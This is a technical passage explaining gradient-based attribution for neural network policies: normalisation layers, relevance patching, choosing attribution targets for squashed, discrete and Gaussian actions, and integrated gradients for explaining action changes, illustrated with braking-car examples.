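$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

The proof treats the two steps of LayerNorm separately. Subtracting the mean preserves the total of the contributions, but rescaling removes almost all of it. If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total remains.

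By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying all inputs by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, the gradient × input scores add up to $k$ times the output. A linear layer without added constants has $k = 1$, and normalisation has $k = 0$ apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Many language models also contain gates that multiply two linear functions of the same input, which gives $k = 2$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify halving the gradient at such gates, because the full gradient would double the attribution.

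Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero restores the correct total but doesn't divide it sensibly between the inputs. Along the path from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the output of RMSNorm is constant except very near zero, where $\epsilon$ matters. With $\epsilon$ at 0.00001, the exact integral gives scores of 4.49 for $x_1$ and −3.65 for $x_2$. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.00000001 changes these to 6.37 and −5.52, although the output stays the same to five decimal places. An estimate with 50 evenly spaced steps would miss the region near zero and produce a total of about zero. A previous observation is a safer baseline, provided the path stays away from zero.

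Ali and colleagues hold the divisor constant when computing gradients, as they do with attention weights, by applying *detach* to the square root in the denominator. Gradient × input then preserves the total again.

In the paper's test on whole networks, the sums of ordinary gradient × input scores for a classifier of handwritten digits were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have matched. When both the attention weights and the normalisation scales were frozen, the sums followed the outputs closely. The paper attributes the small deviations mainly to constants in the linear layers.

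### Freezing normalisation improved the ranking

The same paper compares the two kinds of freezing on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. The restoring test from the previous section adds inputs in order of their scores, and a higher result is better. A pruning test replaces words in order of absolute score, smallest first, and measures how far the output moves, so a lower result is better.

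| Frozen | Restoring: film reviews (SST-2) | Restoring: emotions in tweets | Restoring: molecules | Restoring: mean of nine | Pruning: film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.728 | 2.10 |
| Attention | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.737 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.783 | 1.56 |

Freezing normalisation alone improved both tests on all nine datasets and accounts for most of the gain from freezing both normalisation and attention. A transformer normalises each token's vector separately, so the scores within each vector add up to nearly zero at that stage, whether the word is crucial or irrelevant. This may be why freezing the normalisation scale improved the ranking of words much more than freezing attention did. However, the classifiers were small by current standards, and the tests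 measure the order of the scores, not their size.

### Relevance patching

Freezing the normalisation scale can also improve estimates of the effect of replacing an internal activation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but modifies the gradient. The method freezes the normalisation scale, replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, and halves the gradient at gates. It does not freeze attention.

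A frozen scale suits this task because replacing a vector often changes its direction more than its length. If (4, 3) replaces (3, 4), the divisor stays the same and $y_1$ rises by 0.283. The frozen gradient predicts this rise exactly, while the full gradient predicts 0.317. If (−3, −4) replaces (3, 4), $y_1$ falls from 0.849 to −0.849. The frozen gradient is exact again, but the full gradient predicts no change because the vector moves only along the direction in which the derivative is zero.

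Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of sentences in which a language model has to work out who received an object. They correlated the estimates with the true effects of activation patching in eight models:

| Model and location | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
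| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The *residual stream* is the running sum to which every layer adds its output, and MLPs are the layers between attention stages that process each token separately. Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Accuracy was much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than in the others. Multiplying every estimate by a constant factor also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a method could score well here and still estimate every effect at half its true size.

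Arora and colleagues applied a version that also freezes attention to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. About 200 neurons chosen by this method were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in simple sentences. The method needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. On a benchmark for finding larger parts, such as whole attention heads, the method and ordinary attribution patching had the same average error, 0.08.

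The choice of gradient can change the explanation substantially. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with a form of attribution patching based on integrated gradients, across six tasks and five models. The mean rank correlation between the two methods' scores was only 0.36. The sets of heads and MLPs that the two methods selected for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. This was lower than the overlap of 0.56 between the sets that the integrated-gradient method selected for two different tasks.

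### Removing LayerNorm did not help

If normalisation were the main source of error in attribution patching, a network without it should be easier to analyse. Baroni and colleagues built such networks from four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in one LayerNorm at a time with a fixed average, and trained the model briefly after each replacement to restore its performance. The largest model's prediction loss rose by only about 0.03.

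They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small, using 480 sentences from the same kind of task that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used. They patched the residual stream, where earlier work had attributed the poor estimates to LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports the same finding.

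This does not necessarily conflict with relevance patching, which raised the correlation from 0.753 to 0.968 at the same location in the same model. Relevance patching also changes how the gradient passes through activation functions, which remain in the networks without LayerNorm and are the likelier source of most of the gain. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) similarly traces most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the patch, and counts LayerNorm "in its operating regime" among the linear parts of that path.

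The corrections may also depend on one another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* reports much larger gains from combining frozen normalisation with halved gradients at multiplications than from either alone. Removing the freeze from its full method usually made the scores worse. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered yes/no questions, deleting the highest-scoring words reduced its confidence by 0.69 with the freeze and 0.36 without it. For one Qwen model, however, the same measure was as good or better without the freeze on all six datasets. Running relevance patching with only the normalisation frozen, and then with only the activation functions changed, would show how much each contributes.

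Baroni and colleagues also measured the error that freezing the scale causes when a component is removed. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct next word with the scale frozen, then compared the estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49 percent of the average effect in the original GPT-2 Small, and zero in the version without LayerNorm. Subtracting a head's output changes the length of the vector, so the divisor changes too, as it did when $x_2$ became zero in the example. Normalisation then amplifies what remains, which partly hides the loss. A frozen scale therefore does not reliably show what a policy would do without one of its components, even if it improves the ranking of inputs.

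### Observations normalised by running statistics

Many policies also normalise their observations. During training, the program keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for each input and passes $z = (x - m)/s$ to the network. For any single action, $m$ and $s$ are constants, so this step doesn't make contributions cancel as LayerNorm does. But like other preprocessing, it sets the units of the gradient (here standard deviations) and the baseline (here the running mean).

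Both can change during training even if the policy's behaviour does not. Suppose braking falls by 0.05 for each extra metre of gap, and the running statistics for the gap are a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 15. After more training in dense traffic, these become 25 and 10, but the policy still responds to a gap in metres in exactly the same way. At a gap of 30 metres, the gradient with respect to $z$ changes from −0.75 to −0.5, and gradient × input from +1.0 to −0.25. An engineer comparing the two versions might conclude that the policy had reversed its use of the gap. Dividing each gradient by $s$ gives the slope per metre, and using the same baseline in metres for both versions makes their gradient × input scores comparable.

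An input that hardly varied in training can have a very large slope in its original units. If the lane offset had a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a slope of 0.2 per standard deviation is 20 per metre. That slope is real, but it applies to the narrow range of offsets the policy mostly saw in training. Many programs also clip $z$, for example at −10 and 10. The policy then receives the same input for an offset of 10 centimetres as for one of a metre, and the derivative beyond the limit is exactly zero.

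### Batch statistics

*Batch normalisation* calculates each feature's mean and standard deviation across a batch of observations, not across the entries of one vector, so in training mode the other observations in the batch influence the action. A gap of 30 metres becomes −0.46 in a batch with gaps of 20 and 70 metres, but 0 in a batch with gaps of 20 and 40. The derivative of one car's braking has nonzero entries for the other cars' observations, which an attribution omits if it lists only that car's own inputs.

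In inference mode, batch normalisation uses stored averages instead, so it is a fixed linear rescaling plus a constant. Baroni and colleagues contrast it with LayerNorm for this reason. Attributions for a deployed policy should use inference mode. In common software, a forward pass in training mode also updates the stored averages, so calculating attributions in that mode can change the policy.

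## The output layer: squashed, discrete and multi-part actions

The last stage of a policy turns the network's raw output into an action, either by limiting its size or by picking one action from a list. The derivative of this stage is often close to zero, especially when the action is near its size limit or the policy is nearly certain of its choice. Computing an attribution therefore requires choosing which quantity to differentiate, and that choice can change the explanation.

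### Squashing with tanh

In continuous control, actions are quantities such as torque or braking force. Many policies keep each one within its limits by passing the raw output $h$ through the hyperbolic tangent:

$$u = \tanh(h), \qquad \frac{du}{dh} = 1 - u^2$$

The function is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1, which stand for the actuator's limits. Its slope is 1 at $u = 0$, 0.19 at $u = 0.9$ and 0.02 at $u = 0.99$.

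In the attention example with two hazards, the overall rating was 1.762, with slopes of 1.091 for the car ahead and −0.091 for the pedestrian. If this rating is the raw output, the action is $\tanh(1.762) = 0.943$, or 94 percent of full braking. The slope of tanh at 1.762 is 0.111, which shrinks the concept slopes to 0.121 and −0.010. Gradient × input gives the car ahead a score of 0.243, although braking is 0.943 and would be zero if both ratings were zero.

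The slope shrinks quickly as the action nears its limit. If the rating of the car ahead rises from 2 to 4, braking increases only from 0.943 to 0.999, while its slope with respect to that rating falls from 0.121 to 0.0016. A policy at full throttle or full braking can therefore look insensitive to the concept that caused that action.

Tanh multiplies each row of the policy Jacobian by a single number, so it does not change which concept ranks first for one action component at one observation. It does distort comparisons across observations or components. For example, averaging gradients over a drive gives moderate braking a lot of weight and emergency stops almost none.

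Saturated actions are common. In a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, *Beyond Distributions* (2025) found that 46.4 percent of the raw action samples, which include the policy's exploration noise, lay where the slope of tanh is below 0.05. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why policies drift towards the limits. If the reward does not penalise effort and the action enters the dynamics linearly, each best action maximises a linear function over an interval, so it generally lies at one end. They replaced the usual continuous policies with ones that could choose only the two extremes, and performance hardly fell on most of their simulated tasks. Penalising large actions can reduce saturation.

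### Attributing the raw output

The simplest remedy is to differentiate $h$ instead of $u$, which is the same as dividing the gradient by $1 - u^2$. This restores the slopes of 1.091 and −0.091 and shows which concepts push the policy towards braking, but it no longer predicts how braking will change. For example, a concept that moves $h$ from 3 to 5 gets a large score, although the action changes by only 0.005. Predicting the effect of sensor noise still requires the derivative of $u$, which is correctly near zero.

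A small slope at the output also does not mean that the policy failed to learn. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, tested this on a simulated cart that has to reach a target as fast as possible. The optimal strategy is full thrust one way and then the other. Standard soft actor-critic scored −31.6, close to the −30.3 of a hand-tuned optimal controller, and its actions had a magnitude of 0.9 or above in 32 percent of evaluation steps. When Shamass restored the gradient lost to the factor $1 - u^2$ during training, the policy stayed at the limits for 99 percent of steps, mostly failed to switch direction in time and scored −195.5. Removing the factor in attribution is harmless because it changes only the explanation, not what the policy learns.

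### Clipping

Some policies clip the raw output instead, replacing anything beyond the limit with the limit. The derivative is 1 inside the limits, 0 outside and undefined at the boundary. Beyond the limits, clipping therefore sets every concept's slope to zero, whereas tanh preserves the slopes' relative sizes. (In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh also produces zero slopes once the raw output exceeds about 9, because the result rounds to 1.) *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses tanh to limit an underwater robot's thrusters because clipping removes the training gradient for any sample beyond the limit.

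Clipping often happens outside the network, in the simulator or the actuator, where automatic differentiation doesn't account for it. If the network outputs a braking command of 11 metres per second squared but the car can deliver only 8, the gradient describes a command the car doesn't carry out, and the attributions add up to the wrong amount of braking.

It is still worth attributing the unclipped value and reporting how far it exceeds the limit. Here the excess is 3, so if braking rises by 0.3 for each metre per second of closing speed, closing speed would have to fall by about 10 metres per second before the brakes eased at all. This is more informative than a derivative of zero, provided that the slope stays the same over such a large change. The next section discusses that assumption.

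### Discrete actions: probability, logit or difference

A policy with a list of possible actions usually computes a score for each, called a *logit*, and converts the logits to probabilities with the same softmax function that attention uses. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$ and $\pi_a$ its probability, then

$$\nabla \pi_a = \pi_a \Big( \nabla z_a - \sum_b \pi_b \nabla z_b \Big)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to all inputs. The formula has the same form as the derivative of the attention weights.

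For example, a policy might choose between braking and driving on, with the logit for braking higher by 4. This difference is the *log-odds* of braking, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The probability of braking is 0.982, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018. In this example, each unit of own speed raises both logits by 3, while each unit of closing speed raises the logit for braking by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5.

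| Target | Slope for own speed | Slope for closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of braking | 3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of braking | 0 | 0.018 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 0 | 0.018 |
| Difference between the logits | 0 | 1 |

The logit makes own speed look six times as important as closing speed, although own speed has no influence on the choice. The probability gives own speed the correct score of zero but makes closing speed look negligible. Only the difference between the logits avoids both errors.

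Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities and their gradients unchanged but can alter the gradient of each logit arbitrarily. Two policies that always behave identically can therefore have very different attribution maps for their logits. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas generally prefer to use probabilities, except with methods that suffer from vanishing gradients.

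Others choose logits because of those vanishing gradients. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target's logit by $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$, which approaches zero as the network becomes certain. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying incomplete data, uses the logit of the predicted class to avoid this. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found, in tests on classifiers with planted backdoors, that attributing logits located the relevant region better. It adds that attribution methods often leave unclear which output to attribute.

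The disagreement largely disappears if the target is the difference between two actions' logits. Since $z_a - z_b = \log(\pi_a/\pi_b)$, the difference depends only on the probabilities, which answers Lerma and Lucas's objection to logits. Its gradient also has no factor that goes to zero as the policy becomes certain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes a similar argument for tracing a language model's output to its training data, and adds that a saturated stage earlier in the network can still make the gradient small.

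### One alternative or all of them

With more than two actions, the log-odds of action $a$ compare it with all the others together. Rearranging the softmax derivative gives

$$\nabla \pi_a = \pi_a (1 - \pi_a) \Big( \nabla z_a - \sum_{b \neq a} \alpha_b \nabla z_b \Big), \qquad \alpha_b = \frac{\pi_b}{1 - \pi_a}$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the log-odds. It equals the action's own gradient minus an average of its rivals' gradients, weighted by how likely each rival is. At any single point, the gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds differ only in scale, so they rank the inputs identically. This explains why Lerma and Lucas saw little difference between maps of probabilities and maps of log-probabilities for a method that uses one gradient, but did see one for a method that averages gradients along a path, where the scale changes from step to step.

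Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested such contrasts on image classifiers. They shifted images slightly along the gradients of several targets. Following the gradient of the plain logit raised the logit, whereas following that of the contrast with all rivals, or with the runner-up alone, raised the probability and the accuracy. In another test, on bird photographs, they kept only the regions that counted in favour of the second most likely species. Its probability relative to the top species rose from 0.288 to 0.759 when they chose the regions by contrast, but only to 0.461 by logit.

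Comparing the action with one named alternative gives a more specific explanation. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) subtract the gradient of an alternative word from that of the word a language model predicted, then multiply by the input. When the model predicts "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", ordinary gradient × input mostly marks the word just before the prediction. Contrasting "barking" with "crying" marks "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" marks "stop". On sentences where grammar determines which earlier word matters, the contrastive scores matched that word better overall than the ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. Similarly, "why brake instead of driving on?" and "why brake instead of changing lanes?" can have different correct answers.

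Game-playing agents often output no probabilities, only an estimate of the future reward for each action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows that using the chosen action's estimate as the attribution target can make irrelevant features look important. In one chess position, the best move uses a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so it gets a high importance score. Puri and colleagues apply a softmax to the values, which removes effects common to all moves, and reduce the score of any piece that changes how the other moves compare with one another.

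In a test of the resulting maps, 40 chess players solved 72 percent of puzzles with these maps, 57 percent with no map and 25 percent with maps based on the value of the chosen move. The 25 percent figure is surprisingly low and conflicts with the paper's description of those maps as marginally better than none. The method removes pieces instead of computing gradients, but its argument about the target also applies to gradients. The corresponding target is the difference between two estimated values. A softmax of value estimates is less convenient, because multiplying all rewards by 100 would saturate it without changing how the agent plays.

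### Argmax and margins

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action applies *argmax*, which outputs that action's index. A small change to the input either leaves the index unchanged or switches it, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at a tie. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe the common practice of attributing the chosen action's score instead in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They object that this does not explain why the agent chose that action over the others.

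The usual substitute that does is the *margin*, the chosen action's score minus the runner-up's:

$$m = z_a - \max_{b \neq a} z_b$$

The margin is positive while the agent keeps its choice and reaches zero when it switches. In the two-action example, the margin is 4 and its slope with respect to closing speed is 1. If that slope stays constant, the agent would stop braking if closing speed fell by about 4 metres per second.

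Margins work badly when the runner-up is nearly the same action. If a policy chooses among ten levels of braking, the runner-up to level 7 is probably level 6 or 8, and the margin explains the fine adjustment but not why the car is braking at all. Grouping the actions solves this. The log-odds of braking at any level are

$$\log \sum_{a \in \text{brake}} e^{z_a} - \log \sum_{b \notin \text{brake}} e^{z_b}$$

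The runner-up action can also change between two observations, which makes the gradient of the margin jump even though the policy has changed smoothly. Measuring the margin against a fixed alternative action avoids this.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, reach a similar preference from experience with that method. They trust logit differences most, partly because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. But a difference can grow because the chosen action's logit rose or because its rival's fell, and they warn that damaging the network can be enough to lower the rival's logit. They therefore recommend also checking the two logits individually.

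### Gaussian policies

According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), the most common action distribution in continuous control is a Gaussian squashed by tanh. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of a standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy then draws $h = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise, and applies tanh to $h$. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can depend on the observation, so each can be attributed separately, $\mu$ to explain the typical action and $\sigma$ to explain how much the action varies.

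Differentiating a single sampled action mixes a concept's effects on the mean and the spread, because $\nabla h = \nabla\mu + \varepsilon \nabla\sigma$. The sign of the result can therefore change with the sampled noise $\varepsilon$. If a concept has a slope of 0.2 on the mean and 0.1 on the spread, its slope on the sampled action is 0.3 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and −0.1 when $\varepsilon = -3$. The log-probability of the sampled action is no better as a target, since its derivative with respect to the mean is $(h - \mu)/\sigma^2$, which is zero when the sampled action equals the mean.

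When the agent acts on the mean alone, as many do after training, the spread has no effect on behaviour and needs no attribution. When the agent samples its actions, the spread can change the average action. With a mean of 1.762 and no spread, braking is 0.943. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, average braking falls to about 0.81, because tanh limits the samples above the mean much more than those below it. Fog that raised only the spread would therefore weaken the car's braking on average, but an attribution of the mean would give fog a score of zero.

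### Actions with several components

Most robots and vehicles control several quantities at once. The clearest explanation treats each component of the action separately, using its row of the policy Jacobian. A single score for the whole action requires combining the rows.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, do this for a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The model outputs a short sequence of actions, which they average to a vector $u$. They then project $u$ on its own direction, $d = u/\lVert u \rVert$, treated as a constant. Since the derivative of $u \cdot d$ is $J^\top d$, the gradient of this score is

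$$\frac{J^\top u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

Another option is the squared norm $\lVert u \rVert^2 = u^\top u$, the sum of the squared components, whose gradient is

$$2 J^\top u$$

The second gradient is the first multiplied by $2\lVert u \rVert$, the same positive number for every input. For an action computed in a single step, the two targets therefore rank the inputs identically. Policies that refine an action over many steps need separate treatment. Freezing the direction does not change the gradient, because the derivative of the ordinary norm is also $J^\top u / \lVert u \rVert$. It does matter for methods that average gradients along a path, because $u$ changes direction along it.

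Suppose the car steers by 2 degrees and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and its steering depends only on the lane offset.

| | Own speed | Gap | Closing speed | Lane offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Steering (degrees) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Projection on fixed direction | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.21 | −2.83 |
| Squared norm | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −16 |

Lane offset dominates both combined scores. But if the engineer records steering in radians, the last entry in the table shrinks from −16 to −0.005 and closing speed ranks first. Changing an action component's units rescales both its slope and its size, so the components need a common scale before they are combined.

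Both targets also ignore a component whose value is zero. If two influences on the steering cancel and the car drives straight, neither gets any credit, and the gradient of the squared norm is zero when a robot is holding still. Components near their limits also get little weight. After tanh, a component with value $u$ enters the sum with a weight of $u(1-u^2)$, which is largest at $u = 0.58$ and about twenty times smaller at $u = 0.99$. Averaging over a sequence of actions can also hide movement, because a movement forward followed by an equal movement back averages to zero.

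| Output | Sensible target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Value squashed by tanh | Raw output before tanh | Gives large scores to changes that hardly alter the action |
| Clipped value | Unclipped value and its excess over the limit | Describes a command that the actuator cannot carry out |
| Probabilities of discrete actions | Log-odds of the chosen action, or of a group of actions | Mixes the reasons for rejecting different alternatives |
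| Highest-scoring action (argmax) | Margin to the runner-up or to a named alternative | Explains a trivial difference if the two actions are nearly the same |
| Estimated value of each action | Difference between two values | Leaves out what makes the whole situation good or bad |
| Gaussian distribution | Mean and spread, separately | The mean alone misses concepts that act through the spread |
| Several components | One component, or a projection on a fixed direction after scaling | The projection depends on units and ignores components near zero |

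## From a slope to a change: explaining a difference between two actions

Suppose an agent's observation moves from $x$ to $x'$ and its action from $u$ to $u'$. Explaining the difference means dividing $u' - u$ among the concepts that changed. For a linear policy, each concept's share is its slope times its change, as in the motorway example. In a neural network, the slopes also change between the two observations, so these products usually don't add up to the change in the action, and some can have the wrong sign.

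Both problems occur in the policy with two hazards, which uses attention to combine the ratings of the car ahead and a pedestrian, then passes the result through tanh. Suppose the car ahead turns off while a pedestrian approaches the road, so the ratings go from (2, 0) to (0, 1). Braking falls from 0.943 to 0.624 of its maximum, a change of −0.319. The slopes at the starting ratings are 0.121 for the car and −0.010 for the pedestrian. Multiplying each slope by the change in its rating gives predicted changes of −0.243 and −0.010, which together leave a fifth of the actual change unexplained. The negative value for the pedestrian also makes it appear that the pedestrian caused the policy to brake slightly less.

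### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients replaces the starting slope with the average slope on the straight line between the two observations. The line is $x(t) = x + t(x' - x)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the attribution of concept $i$ is

$$A_i = (x'_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}\big(x(t)\big)\, dt$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the action changes at the rate

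$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}\,(x'_i - x_i)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $u' - u$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. This argument works if the function has kinks, but not if it has jumps. For example, an argmax action has a gradient of zero on both sides of a switch, so integrated gradients would give every concept an attribution of zero even though the action changed.

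*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why two runs of a bank's forecasting system disagree, with the inputs of the earlier run as the baseline. For the two hazards, the slopes develop as follows:

| $t$ | Car ahead | Pedestrian | Braking | Slope for car | Slope for pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.943 | 0.121 | −0.010 |
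| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.868 | 0.253 | −0.006 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.741 | 0.389 | 0.063 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.611 | 0.376 | 0.251 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.565 | 0.208 | 0.473 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.624 | 0.044 | 0.567 |
| Average over the line | – | – | – | 0.265 | 0.212 |

The car's rating falls by 2 and the pedestrian's rises by 1, so the attributions are −0.531 and +0.212, which add up to −0.319.

Both slopes change along the path in ways that the starting slopes don't show. The pedestrian's slope changes sign about a quarter of the way along, once the two ratings are close enough that the effect of the pedestrian's own rating outweighs the effect of taking attention from the car. The car's slope triples at first because braking moves out of the flat part of tanh, then shrinks as the car loses attention.

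### How the baseline changes the question

The same formula answers a different question for each baseline. Here are three ways to explain the braking of 0.62 at the new observation, (0, 1), assuming that the average ratings over a drive are 1 and 0.5:

| Baseline | Braking at baseline | Car ahead | Pedestrian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazards, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average input, (1, 0.5) | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
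| Previous observation, (2, 0) | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.21 | −0.32 |

With a zero baseline, the attribution explains why the car is braking at all, and the pedestrian accounts for all of the braking. The car ahead gets a score of zero because its rating equals the baseline, so the explanation does not show that that car has just turned off. With the average input as the baseline, the attribution explains why the policy is braking slightly less than it would in typical conditions. Only a baseline set to the previous observation explains the change in braking.

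*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends choosing a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image, and checking that the network's output there is close to zero. Many quantities that a policy receives, such as the gap, have no value that means an absence of signal. If the inputs are standardised, a baseline of zero is the average observation. For weather forecasts, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) interprets this baseline as a neutral state of the atmosphere. But an average can be an impossible observation. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its average position is inside the obstacle.

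Attributing each action separately from the zero baseline and subtracting the results gives −0.943 for the car and +0.624 for the pedestrian. These scores also add up to −0.319, because the subtraction is equivalent to integrating along a path from (2, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). Completeness therefore doesn't determine a unique attribution.

### Why two complete methods disagree

The Shapley value changes one concept at a time and averages over all possible orders. With two concepts there are two orders:

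| Method | Car ahead | Pedestrian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting slopes | −0.243 | −0.010 | −0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.531 | 0.212 | −0.319 |
| Car changes first | −0.943 | 0.624 | −0.319 |
| Pedestrian changes first | −0.315 | −0.0035 | −0.319 |
| Shapley value | −0.629 | 0.310 | −0.319 |

Raising the pedestrian's rating from 0 to 1 hardly changes braking when the car is rated 2, but increases it by 0.624 when the car is gone. The Shapley value averages these two effects, whereas integrated gradients changes both ratings together and uses the slopes at intermediate values.

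The two methods give identical scores when the action is a quadratic function of the concepts, even if the concepts interact, because both methods divide every interaction equally. They differ here because the softmax and tanh both make the strength of the interaction vary with the concepts' values. Most smooth policies are approximately quadratic over short distances, so the two methods should nearly agree when consecutive observations are close together.

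Axioms narrow the choice but don't settle it. According to a theorem that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* takes from economics, a method must integrate along some path, or average over several, if it is to satisfy four conditions:

- the scores are complete;
- an input that the function ignores gets zero;
- the attribution for a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their attributions;
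- networks with identical behaviour get identical scores.

Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that have interchangeable roles and equal values. The Shapley value also does this, but it averages over several paths.

The paper's example is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller input along the straight line between those points. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. The paper describes a preference for either result as "somewhat subjective". For a policy, the choice can depend on how the attribution will be used. Someone who will switch whole concepts on and off needs the effects of complete replacements, which the Shapley value uses, while someone studying a gradual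 change needs the slopes along the path, which integrated gradients uses.

### A procedure for explaining an action change

1. Choose the two observations and a target, and use the same target for both. For a discrete choice, the log-odds against a fixed alternative are suitable.
2. Divide the line between the observations into $n$ equal steps and compute the gradient at the middle of each step.
3. Average the gradients and multiply each component by the change in its concept.
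4. Run the policy on both observations, compare the measured change with the sum of the attributions, and increase $n$ until the two are close. Report the remaining difference, the residual, with the scores.
5. Test the largest attributions by changing those concepts and running the policy again.

The relative size of the scores depends on the target. If the target is the raw output before tanh, which changes by −1.03, the car's score is −1.35 and the pedestrian's is +0.32. The car's score is then more than four times the pedestrian's in magnitude, instead of two and a half times.

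The accuracy of the total depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* takes it at the end of each step. In the hazard example, ten such steps give a total of −0.281, which is 12 percent short, and 24 are needed to come within 5 percent. Taking the gradient at the midpoints of five steps gives −0.323, an error of about 1 percent. The paper reports that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 percent for most of its networks, but it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

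*IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's prediction among its layers, avoids the residual by crediting each step with the measured change in the output instead of the gradient. When these changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, so the total is exact for any number of steps. This works because only one layer's contribution changes on each segment of the path. When several concepts change at once, each step's measured change still has to be divided among them, and the natural way to do that is with the gradient.

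A small residual shows that the integration is accurate in total, although errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum. If the residual does not shrink as $n$ grows, the gradient is usually missing something, such as the effect of a hard threshold or a frozen attention weight.

In the final step, it is best to make each replacement in both the old and the new observation. Restoring the car's old rating in the new observation raises braking by 0.315, and giving the car its new rating in the old observation lowers braking by 0.943. Both tests confirm that the car's departure reduced braking, and the attribution of −0.531 lies between the two effects. The pedestrian's effect depends on the observation. Removing the pedestrian from the new observation lowers braking by 0.624, but adding the pedestrian to the old one changes it by only −0.0035. The score of +0.212 therefore needs the qualification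 that the pedestrian raised braking only because the car had gone.

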